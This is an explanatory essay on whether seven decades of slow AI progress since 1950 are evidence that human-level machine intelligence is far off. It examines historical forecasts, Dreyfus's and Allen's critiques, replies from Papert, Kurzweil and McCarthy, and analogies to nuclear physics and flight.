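# Is the slow progress of AI since 1950 evidence that machine intelligence is far off?

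## The question and the record since 1950

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers have worked at it since about 1950, and from the start many of them wanted a machine as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, not just programs for single jobs such as playing chess or translating Russian. For most of that time such a machine looked far off. Some people infer that it still is, because a goal that so many able researchers have missed for so long must be very hard. Others reply that old fields sometimes change suddenly, so seventy years of slow progress are a poor guide to the next ten.

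The goal here is human-level machine intelligence, a computer system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a person. People who judge AI's record have often had other goals in mind. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and later conceded that they might have done better to specify "most". Other forecasters were thinking of a chess champion, or a machine that could hold its own in a five-minute conversation. A timeline, or forecast of when the machine will arrive, can be right under one of these definitions and badly wrong under another.

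### From Turing to the expert systems

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool people at least three times in ten. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks misreports the forecast as a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person, which is a much harder test.

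Turing thought the difficulty lay mainly in programming, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to 3,000 person-years. Brooks estimates that people had done a million person-years of AI research by 2018. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

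The field got its name in August 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to make a significant advance that summer on one or more of their problems, which included language, abstraction and self-improvement. They thought slow computers might be an obstacle, but the major one was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

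Two other pioneers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, were bolder about dates. Their paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) presents an address that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, with four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a computer would be world chess champion. This took forty years, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which dates it to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Sullivan, in a 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, cites the Robbins problem, a puzzle from the 1930s whose proof came in 1996. This fits the prediction fairly well if "discover" is read loosely, since a mathematician had posed the problem and others had spent decades on it.

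The remaining two predictions have no firm date. One was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon evidently thought this was close, because he mentioned in the same address a machine at the University of Illinois that composed in the manner of Palestrina. Forty years later, Sullivan knew of no computer music that had met this standard. The other was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the fuller wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of qualitative statements about them. Computer models did become influential in psychology, but nobody has found an easy way to check whether most theories take this form.

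None of the four predictions was a forecast of human-level machine intelligence. Simon insisted in his email *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998) that they had nothing to do with Turing's test. The 1957 address did predict machines that could handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind, but only "in a visible future", without giving a year. Chess mattered because people expected broader intelligence to come with it. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for a grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a history in which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have the core of human intellect, but the machine that eventually became chess champion could only play chess.

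By the early 1970s, an official review had expressed disappointment with AI's progress. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research, and he took two months. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) found respectable but modest results in practical automation and in computer studies of the nervous system. He thought the work on robots and general problem-solving, which was meant to connect these two areas, had failed. The best chess programs played like a good county club amateur, and the general-purpose program that researchers wanted seemed "as remote as ever".

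Lighthill also gave a reason for the slow progress, which makes his report better evidence than a bare count of years. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge grows far faster than the store. Ten facts form about a thousand groups, and thirty facts form about a billion. A program that searches through the groups works on a toy problem but fails on a real one, and faster computers hardly help. Programs did work, he found, when they were loaded with human knowledge of one narrow domain, but that produced nothing general. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government used the report to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Many researchers still thought the goal attainable. John McCarthy, the lead proposer of the Dartmouth workshop, opened his memo *The Present Scientific Situation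 in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) by affirming that machines would ultimately do any intellectual task that humans can, faster and more reliably.

The next boom, in expert systems, fit Lighthill's observation about narrow domains. These programs store a specialist's knowledge of one job, usually as a long list of rules. One, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to the textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. It shrank soon afterwards because the systems were costly to maintain and many of the firms selling them failed to deliver what they had promised. Senior researchers had seen this coming, and at a panel in 1984 Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too high.

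Muehlhauser thinks the excitement before this bust was about useful products, so the common view of the bust as a second failure to reach human-level machine intelligence is mostly a mistake. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of anything like human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated trends in computer power and had little to do with expert systems.

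### How wrong were the forecasts?

Muehlhauser dates the peak of hype about human-level machine intelligence to 1956–1973, and finds that even then the hype was less extreme than its reputation suggests. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, along with some problem-solving and face-to-face service. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. That report is even weaker evidence of hype, because Minsky denied having said it and the article contained errors such as calling Turing "Ronald".

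Some of the early optimism was real. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. But Claude Shannon, who like Minsky was one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI papers contain no view on the matter. Those who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

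A poll partly corrects for that bias, and one survives from 1972. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported that sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, had estimated when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. In Muehlhauser's version, 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. (Müller and Bostrom print lower figures as percentages, but these add up to 62 and look like head counts.) AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself.

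The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this wait was not much shorter than the ones experts have given in recent polls. The 27 per cent were plainly wrong by 1992. The largest group answered "more than 50 years", and nothing had contradicted them by 2022. If the poll is at all representative, the story that the whole field expected thinking machines within a few years and was then shocked is false, at least for 1972.

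A missed prediction is evidence about the person who made it. Conversable Economist reasonably concludes from Simon's that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism baseless, but does suggest that people excited by their own field tend to understate its difficulties. That is a reason to discount what researchers promise, but the attempts to build machine intelligence are better evidence of how hard it is to build.

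### Two arguments, often run together

Brooks made the argument from slow progress in 2018. He wrote that researchers had worked hard and brilliantly for some sixty years without getting anywhere near human-level intelligence, and that this showed the goal was very hard. Since thousands of them had been working on it all that time, he saw no reason to expect a sudden change soon. The argument relies only on how much time has passed and on the goal not having been reached.

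The other argument would have worked just as well in 1950. It starts from the lack of a theory of how brains produce intelligent behaviour that is detailed enough to guide someone building it. Shannon said at a panel in 1961 that one machine can imitate another only if somebody can describe the other exactly and completely, and that nobody could describe the brain that way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the best-known critic of early AI on related grounds. The Dartmouth conjecture rests on the same assumption, but with more optimism about how soon the description would come. Turing did not share the assumption, and expressly allowed for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how.

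One of the two arguments can fail without the other. If neuroscientists published a complete theory of the brain, the second argument would no longer hold, but the decades of failure would remain. A machine might also start working with no theory behind it, which would make both arguments irrelevant.

Müller and Bostrom reproduce a 2006 poll, taken at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, which suggests that people in the field distinguished between understanding thought and building machines capable of it. About half of those who answered expected that within fifty years researchers would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Only about a fifth expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence in that time. The comparison is rough because different numbers of people answered the two questions, but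 many of them apparently expected that much work would remain after researchers had the theory.

### What seventy empty years are evidence of

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

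Suppose that in 1950 one person thought human-level machine intelligence would take exactly 100 years and another thought it would take exactly 300. Both would have expected no such machine by 2020. (The example stops there because people dispute whether later AI systems have reached human level.) Seventy years without such a machine have a probability of 1 on either view, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not favor either view.

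Real hypotheses are vaguer than that. "About 100 years" can be read as a 1-in-100 chance of success each year, "about 300 years" as 1 in 300, and an optimist's "about 20 years" as 1 in 20. On the 100-year view, the chance of seventy failures in a row is then 0.99 to the power of 70, and the chances for the other two views are calculated the same way. The last column shows how probable each view would be after those failures for someone who began by giving each a probability of one third.

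| View held in 1950 | Chance of success each year | Chance of no success in 70 years | Belief after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 years | 1 in 20 | 2.8% | 2% |
| About 100 years | 1 in 100 | 49% | 38% |
| About 300 years | 1 in 300 | 79% | 60% |

The failure is about 18 times as probable on the 100-year view as on the optimist's, but only 1.6 times as probable on the 300-year view as on the 100-year view. So the record is strong evidence against predictions like Minsky's in 1967, but weak evidence about which of the longer waits is right, and people now argue over the longer waits. The example also assumes that success was as likely in 1955 as in 2015, which is hard to believe because by 2015 there were many more researchers and their computers were much faster.

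### Why chemistry and fusion

The equal thirds in that example were arbitrary. Forecasters usually take their starting probabilities from past cases. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, meaning the share of them that turned out a given way. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, will usually get a better estimate of the time needed by asking how long the last twenty kitchens took than by adding up the steps in the plan. It is harder to choose a reference class for AI. It could go with the sciences that waited a long time for a theory, with big engineering programmes that kept missing their dates, or with attempts to copy something nature already does, such as powered flight. These classes would give different base rates, and a forecaster can easily pick the one that gives the answer they already prefer.

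People who expect sudden change cite chemistry, which was already an old subject when Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911 that nearly all of an atom's mass sits in a tiny charged nucleus. The obvious comparison for the other side is controlled fusion, the attempt to get usable energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Serious work on fusion began at about the same time as AI, and its promised dates have long kept slipping. The sun shows that fusion is possible, much as brains show that intelligence is.

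The two cases also help to distinguish the argument based on elapsed time from the one based on the lack of a theory. Chemists had many successes before anyone knew that atoms had nuclei. Fusion researchers understood the basic reaction before they started, but their work has still taken decades. Two cases not chosen at random cannot supply a base rate, but they can show whether lacking a theory holds a field back and whether having one helps it reach its goal faster.

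## The case that decades without an account of intelligence mean a long wait

Seventy years of failure are stronger evidence that machine intelligence is far off if the failure can be explained and its cause is likely to persist. Critics of AI have often blamed the lack of an account of intelligence, meaning a theory of the brain detailed enough to build from. On this view, researchers fail because they do not know what they are trying to build, and they will keep failing until they find out.

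### Dreyfus on success and stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early and combative version of this argument in a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's results with what Simon and others had promised. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In nearly all of these areas, he thought, researchers had a dramatic early success on easy tasks, announced that much more was coming, and then ran into unexpected difficulties.

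Chess was one of his main examples. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote that the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. A program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Checkers had gone better, and Arthur Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

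In problem solving, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook in 1957. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, could solve small puzzles. But by the end of 1962 Newell was admitting that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Translation had the earliest success and, in Dreyfus's view, the clearest failure. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Over the next ten years American government agencies spent about $16 million and mainly learned more about how complicated grammar and meaning are. Pattern recognition had no easy early successes. Some programs could read hand-printed letters, but for most of them a person had to choose which features to look for.

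Dreyfus saw that slow progress of this kind has two possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. Each further step might be harder but still bring the goal closer, or the field might be like a man climbing a tree to reach the Moon, making progress by a method that can't get him there. Dreyfus believed the second explanation because people seemed to avoid the difficulties that had stopped the programs, and he thought they did so with three kinds of information processing that no digital computer could be programmed to perform.

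One human ability that Dreyfus thought programs lacked was what he called fringe consciousness. Simon had quoted a chess player who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player cannot have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Cues from all over the board, which the player never considers one by one, make that area look interesting. A program without this sense of where to look has to count through the possibilities, and in chess they multiply too fast.

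Another was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its proofs by ignoring minor details. Eight of its twelve rules of logic made large changes to an expression, and four made small ones. But the researchers had sorted the rules into these groups before the program ran. Dreyfus thought this sorting required the insight, and nobody had suggested how a machine might do it.

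The last was tolerance of ambiguity, which Dreyfus thought translation needs. He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who had turned against fully automatic translation. A child is looking for his toy box, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, since the program would need an endless supply of such facts. Dreyfus added that the facts would not be enough, because speakers rely on shared purposes to make a phrase as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd and another when one scientist says it to another at a bomb test.

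Dreyfus therefore expected digital computers to do well at rote association and at formal problems small enough to calculate, but not to cope with everyday life or with formal systems as large as chess. He thought the limit was near, and that nobody could work directly towards building an intelligent machine. In the long run, he thought, it would take an entirely different sort of computer, and the only existing prototype was the human brain, which people hardly understood.

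### Gold from lead

In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists. The alchemists had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, and this early success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold, which no chemical process can do. Dreyfus thought AI researchers were making the same mistake when they took a checkers program as a sign that general intelligence was on its way.

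At the end of the paper he pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they stopped working as alchemists and reached the level of chemistry, "or the even deeper level of the nucleus". (The nucleus is the level that matters, because it determines which element an atom is.) So his analogy allows for success, provided researchers find the right level to work at.

Dreyfus's argument is also much better support for the claim that this method will fail than for the claim that success is far off. An alchemist in 1600 who fully accepted the argument would have had good reason to abandon his furnace, but he could not have told from alchemy's failures whether the discovery of nuclear physics was thirty years away or three hundred. Dreyfus gave no date for his non-digital machines either.

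### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a furious draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that machines have some limits, that the field was stagnating, and that the limits were close to what machines could already do. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help a researcher who does not know where it is. The claim that the limits were close rested heavily on the claim of stagnation, so Papert disputed the stagnation.

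His simplest complaint was that Dreyfus's evidence was old. Most of the examples came from a 1963 anthology that reprinted the earliest work in the field. A history of physics since Newton might not suffer much from leaving out the last ten years, but AI was hardly more than ten years old. In the meantime, a newer chess program by Richard Greenblatt had beaten Dreyfus.

Papert also thought that some of the failures had ordinary causes. The early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly still full of bugs. Dreyfus had contrasted print-reading machines, which kept failing to appear, with the flight to the Moon, which was well under way. Papert replied that the difficulty was making a machine that could read print more cheaply than a typist, and that several dozen models were on sale by 1968. He added that the Moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget.

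Papert's more interesting objection was that an amateur who judged each AI project by how much intelligence it produced would mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. He thought AI was developing as aviation had. The first aviation pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, but by the 1960s a metallurgist could make a basic contribution to supersonic flight without being able to build an aeroplane. The comparison explains how steady progress could look like stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI was progressing, because a field that is stuck can also break up into specialised technical problems. When Lighthill reviewed the field for the British government a few years later, his view of general problem-solving was much closer to Dreyfus's than to Papert's.

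Papert did better on quantities. Dreyfus had put checkers and chess on opposite sides of his boundary, partly because a checkers program could supposedly explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. With only five options at each move, that comes to about 95 trillion sequences, and Papert estimated that a single game would take centuries. He put the average number of legal moves at about seven in checkers and thirty in chess. This is a large difference, but one of degree, and a faster computer or a better program can make up some of it. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do.

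### Which of his claims held

Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He had no training in the field, and most of its experts disagreed with him, but chess, translation and vision all took far longer than they had expected. Some of his reasons were good too. People do rely on cues and background knowledge that they cannot list, and this kept causing trouble for programs made of explicit rules. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the same problem in the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules left out the common sense that the specialists who wrote them had relied on. As a result, the systems broke down in situations that nobody had planned for.

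His claims about digital computers proved wrong. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Translation was his clearest example of failure, but Mitchell's paper lists it with chess and Go among the things that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Today's translation systems run on ordinary digital hardware and use deep learning, in which a program adjusts a large network of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, until its outputs fit a large number of examples.

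The mistake was to assume that if a computer works in discrete steps, its program must consist of explicit rules about rooks or pens. Each step in a neural network is arithmetic, and usually no single step corresponds to anything a chess player or translator would recognise. A process made of small determinate parts need not look that way at a higher level. Papert had come close to this point when he remarked that he saw no trace of the separate cells in his retina when he saw the blue of the sky.

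Capacity also mattered. Mitchell notes that deep networks had existed since the 1970s, and attributes their later success to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Dreyfus correctly identified what the programs of his day could not do, but he could not tell from ten years of disappointing results whether the problem was digital computers in general or small ones running hand-written rules.

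### The argument without the digital computer

Later critics mostly drop the claim that digital computers are the wrong kind of machine, but they still argue that the field lacks a theory of intelligence.

1. Nobody yet has an account of intelligence.
2. Nobody will build human-level machine intelligence without one. *(The argument depends on this.)*
3. Accounts of things as complicated as the brain come slowly. *(The argument depends on this too.)*
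4. So nobody is likely to have an account of intelligence for a long time.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is probably a long way off.

Few people dispute that we lack an account of intelligence, and the conclusions follow if the two marked premises are true. The decades of slow progress are now only part of the argument. They are some evidence that such accounts take a long time to develop, but they are not evidence that anyone needs one to build an intelligent machine.

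### Is an account needed?

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published the fullest defence of the view that machine intelligence requires an account of intelligence. Writing in *Technology Review*, they disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines far more intelligent than people will transform the world. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because writing the software also required a scientific understanding of human cognition, which had barely begun.

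Allen and Greaves gave reasons for this. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning as a choice between three ways to get the software. Researchers could understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without understanding it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Their version is stronger than Dreyfus's because anyone who thinks we can do without a theory of the brain has to defend one of the other two routes.

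An early critic, Cannon (2011), argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology lets people copy systems they do not understand, by modeling and simulating them. Allen and Greaves's answer is that even a good scan has to be completed with knowledge of how the parts behave, and that little of this knowledge exists.

The two sides mean different things by "understanding". To simulate a brain, somebody would have to know what each type of cell does with its inputs, but not why billions of such cells together can hold a conversation or prove a theorem. Similarly, an engineer can simulate the weather from the physics of small parcels of air without a theory of why storms form where they do. So Cannon is right that copying a brain does not need an account of intelligence, and Allen and Greaves are right that it needs a great deal of neuroscience. If that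 neuroscience also comes slowly, copying would be a long way off, but for a different reason from the one in the numbered argument.

Allen and Greaves said less to support their doubts about building intelligence from scratch. They thought that AI research was far from providing an equivalent to the brain, that it was not improving exponentially, and that the complexity that slows down neuroscience would slow it down as well. AI Impacts objects that they did not offer enough evidence for anyone to check this, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Their reasoning also has a gap, because people building a machine don't have to deal with all the complexity that evolution put into the brain. They can look for a simpler design or use a training method that finds a design for them. Whether people have often built things before they could explain them is a historical question,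 but Allen and Greaves's argument assumes that this won't happen with intelligence.

Mitchell argues more cautiously that a limited understanding of intelligence is one reason AI keeps going through cycles of excitement and disappointment. This is a claim about forecasters, and it could be true even if builders need no theory of intelligence. Carmakers and journalists, for example, had promised self-driving cars by 2020, and none of those promises had come true when she wrote in mid-2021.

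She traces the overconfidence to four mistakes. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. Another is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for a machine. Adults can walk down a crowded pavement without thinking about it, but this has been harder to automate than chess, probably because the skills involved were refined over such a long period of evolution that people no longer notice them.

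Another mistake is to describe programs with words for human abilities. Researchers say that programs read or understand, and they name tests after the skills they hope to measure, so the press reports a high score on a "reading comprehension" dataset as machines reading better than people. Often the program has found a statistical pattern that happens to give the right answers on that dataset and fails elsewhere. The last mistake, in Mitchell's view, is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain and could work just as well without a body.

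If she is right, forecasters should be less confident, but it does not obviously follow that they should expect a longer wait. If they do not know what intelligence consists of, they cannot tell how far off machine intelligence is, and it might be close. The mistakes she describes do mostly make forecasts too early, which is a reason to move other people's predicted dates back somewhat. Her examples of what machines could not do are from 2021, and AI has changed so much since then that they are now poor evidence of how much remains to be done.

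### Do accounts come slowly?

Allen and Greaves called the other premise the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find between its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Kurzweil had extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing power, but Allen and Greaves saw no such growth in brain science. They thought it advanced irregularly, through occasional findings such as the discovery that the adult brain can rewire itself.

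The complexity brake plausibly describes how research feels, but a neuroscientist who knows of a hundred open questions may well understand the brain better than a predecessor who knew of ten, because it often takes knowledge to notice a question. Slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves show that science will miss a particular date. To show that the wait is long, Allen and Greaves would have needed some measure of how much understanding it takes to build machine intelligence and how fast scientists are acquiring it. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint.

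In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was mocking, and had cited only an essay from 2001. He also argued that the genome holds far too little information to specify every circuit in the brain separately, so much of the brain's structure must come from repeating a smaller number of patterns. This is a good reply to the idea that scientists will have to explain the brain one circuit at a time. But it does not show that they will find the patterns soon, because a short description can be very hard to discover.

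In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Rodney Brooks compares the field to flight. Researchers had balloons, kites and gliders from 1956, and deep learning gave them the powered aeroplane around 2010. He expects deep learning to change the world about as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to an aeroplane will make possible. It will take rockets, which work on different principles and which, in his analogy, nobody has invented yet.

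Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not be able to put people into orbit. If it were four times as wide, they might never be enough. Two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether such rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy in fuel compared with the pull of the Earth. He thinks people likewise cannot estimate how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve if they do not know what the technology will look like.

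This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with Brooks's conclusion that the goal will be out of reach "for a long, long time". If nobody knows how strong the gravity is, it could be weak. The history of flight gives him little support either. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, in 1969. The same interval after 2010 would end in 2076. That is not a forecast, but Brooks says he usually expects the wait to be ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does, and his analogy does not support that. He admits that he started with the belief and then looked for an analogy to fit it.

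A reader's comment under the post raises a different problem. The Earth and the Moon have only empty space between them, but people could build many useful machines on the way from the AI of 2020 to human-level intelligence, and each might teach them something about minds. The commenter suggests organic chemistry as a better comparison. People once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make increasingly complex ones. If AI is like that, people could develop an account of intelligence piece by piece as they build these machines.

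The physicist David Deutsch agreed that an account is needed, but did not conclude that it must be a long way off. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he wrote that the search for artificial general intelligence had made no progress in six decades and would get nowhere without a new philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. But he thought only a single idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

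According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves similarly allowed that rare and unexpected insights could speed up a science that otherwise advances slowly. The complexity brake is therefore a claim about ordinary progress. It justifies expecting a long wait only if such insights are rare enough for a forecaster to ignore, and Allen and Greaves did not estimate how often they occur.

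## The case that a slow field can change suddenly

If researchers are missing an idea, the year before somebody has it can look much like any other year, with programs failing in the usual ways and experts still pessimistic. The record would look the same whether the idea was five years off or two hundred, so it would be little help in predicting the date. People who argue this way can agree with Allen and Greaves that something is missing, but they do not think anyone can tell how long it will take to find.

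### "1.7 Einsteins"

John McCarthy took this view for decades. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article that quotes him as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so McCarthy apparently meant that money and engineering would help only after somebody had supplied the ideas. The range was a rough guess, since he gave the same one for domestic robots a year later. But a range that wide makes sense for someone who does not know how many ideas are missing. If only one is missing, whoever finds it might finish the job in a few years, but several that each depend on the last could take centuries.

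In his 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy conceded that the theory of AI was making "disappointingly slow" progress. He thought this was no worse than progress in genetics before the DNA breakthrough, and blamed bad ideas about method for keeping people away from the right problems. He also thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme likely to succeed by a given date. He still thought so in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. Allen and Greaves held a similar belief about the need for new ideas, but concluded that the wait would be long.

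McCarthy added that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if people had known how to program them. This is the strongest form of the insight view, because it implies that somebody with the missing ideas could have built the machine in 1977. The claim looks weaker now, given how much deep learning owed to faster chips. If slow hardware was part of the obstacle, it helps explain some of the years without a breakthrough, and people could see hardware improving during those years.

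In the recorded talk *AI will be simple*, McCarthy imagined that AI takes 200 years and somebody then writes a textbook explaining how to do it. He thought the hardest part to write would be the explanation of why nobody had thought of it 200 years before. He gave the example of Leibniz, who invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". George Boole invented that about 150 years later, and even he did not invent predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". The example supports McCarthy's claim that an idea can be simple and still go unnoticed. But it also shows that a simple idea can take a long time to find. Someone in 1700 who thought Boole's logic might turn up any day would have been right that it was simple, but would not have lived to see it.

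### Moonshine

The usual example of sudden change comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about splitting atoms. According to the next day's report in *The Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". The remark had reached New Zealand by 13 September, when Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported, under the words "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) carried almost the same text.

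The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London. According to a reader's comment under the Backreaction post, which cites Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction later that year while waiting for a traffic light in Southampton Row. Rutherford had been discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and on average the experiments used more energy than they released. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter a nucleus easily. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases energy and two neutrons, those two can set off two more nuclei, which can set off four more, and the reaction keeps itself going.

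Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells this story as a warning to colleagues who are sure that human-level machine intelligence is far off. The story usually makes Rutherford look more mistaken than he was. In the *Times* version he was talking about "these processes", meaning the proton experiments, and he was right about them. The New Zealand papers left out that qualification. Backreaction compares getting power from those experiments to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The historian John Jenkin goes further, arguing that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and deliberately played down atomic energy because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. If Jenkin is right, the story is poor evidence about what experts fail to foresee.

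Szilard may have thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the time a traffic light takes to change, but the idea did not produce any power by itself. He did not know which element, if any, would behave as he needed, and physicists learned only at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. The first reactor to sustain a chain reaction ran in 1942, nine years after he had the idea.

### Wright, Fermi and the problem of selection

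The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two more examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concludes that five years before important technologies arrive, they very often seem decades away, even to the people building them.

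Yudkowsky was arguing against waiting for some sign that AI is close before working on how to make it safe, because that sign may never come. He was not trying to forecast a date. His essay also borrows a comparison from Russell, who said that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. That comparison would hold even if everyone accepted a long timeline.

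Wright's guess is the more striking of the two, because few people knew more about gliders and he was still out by a factor of 25. Fermi's is easier to defend. Someone who is 90 per cent confident expects to be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss does not show that he should have given different odds. He was also estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, rather than predicting that it was decades away.

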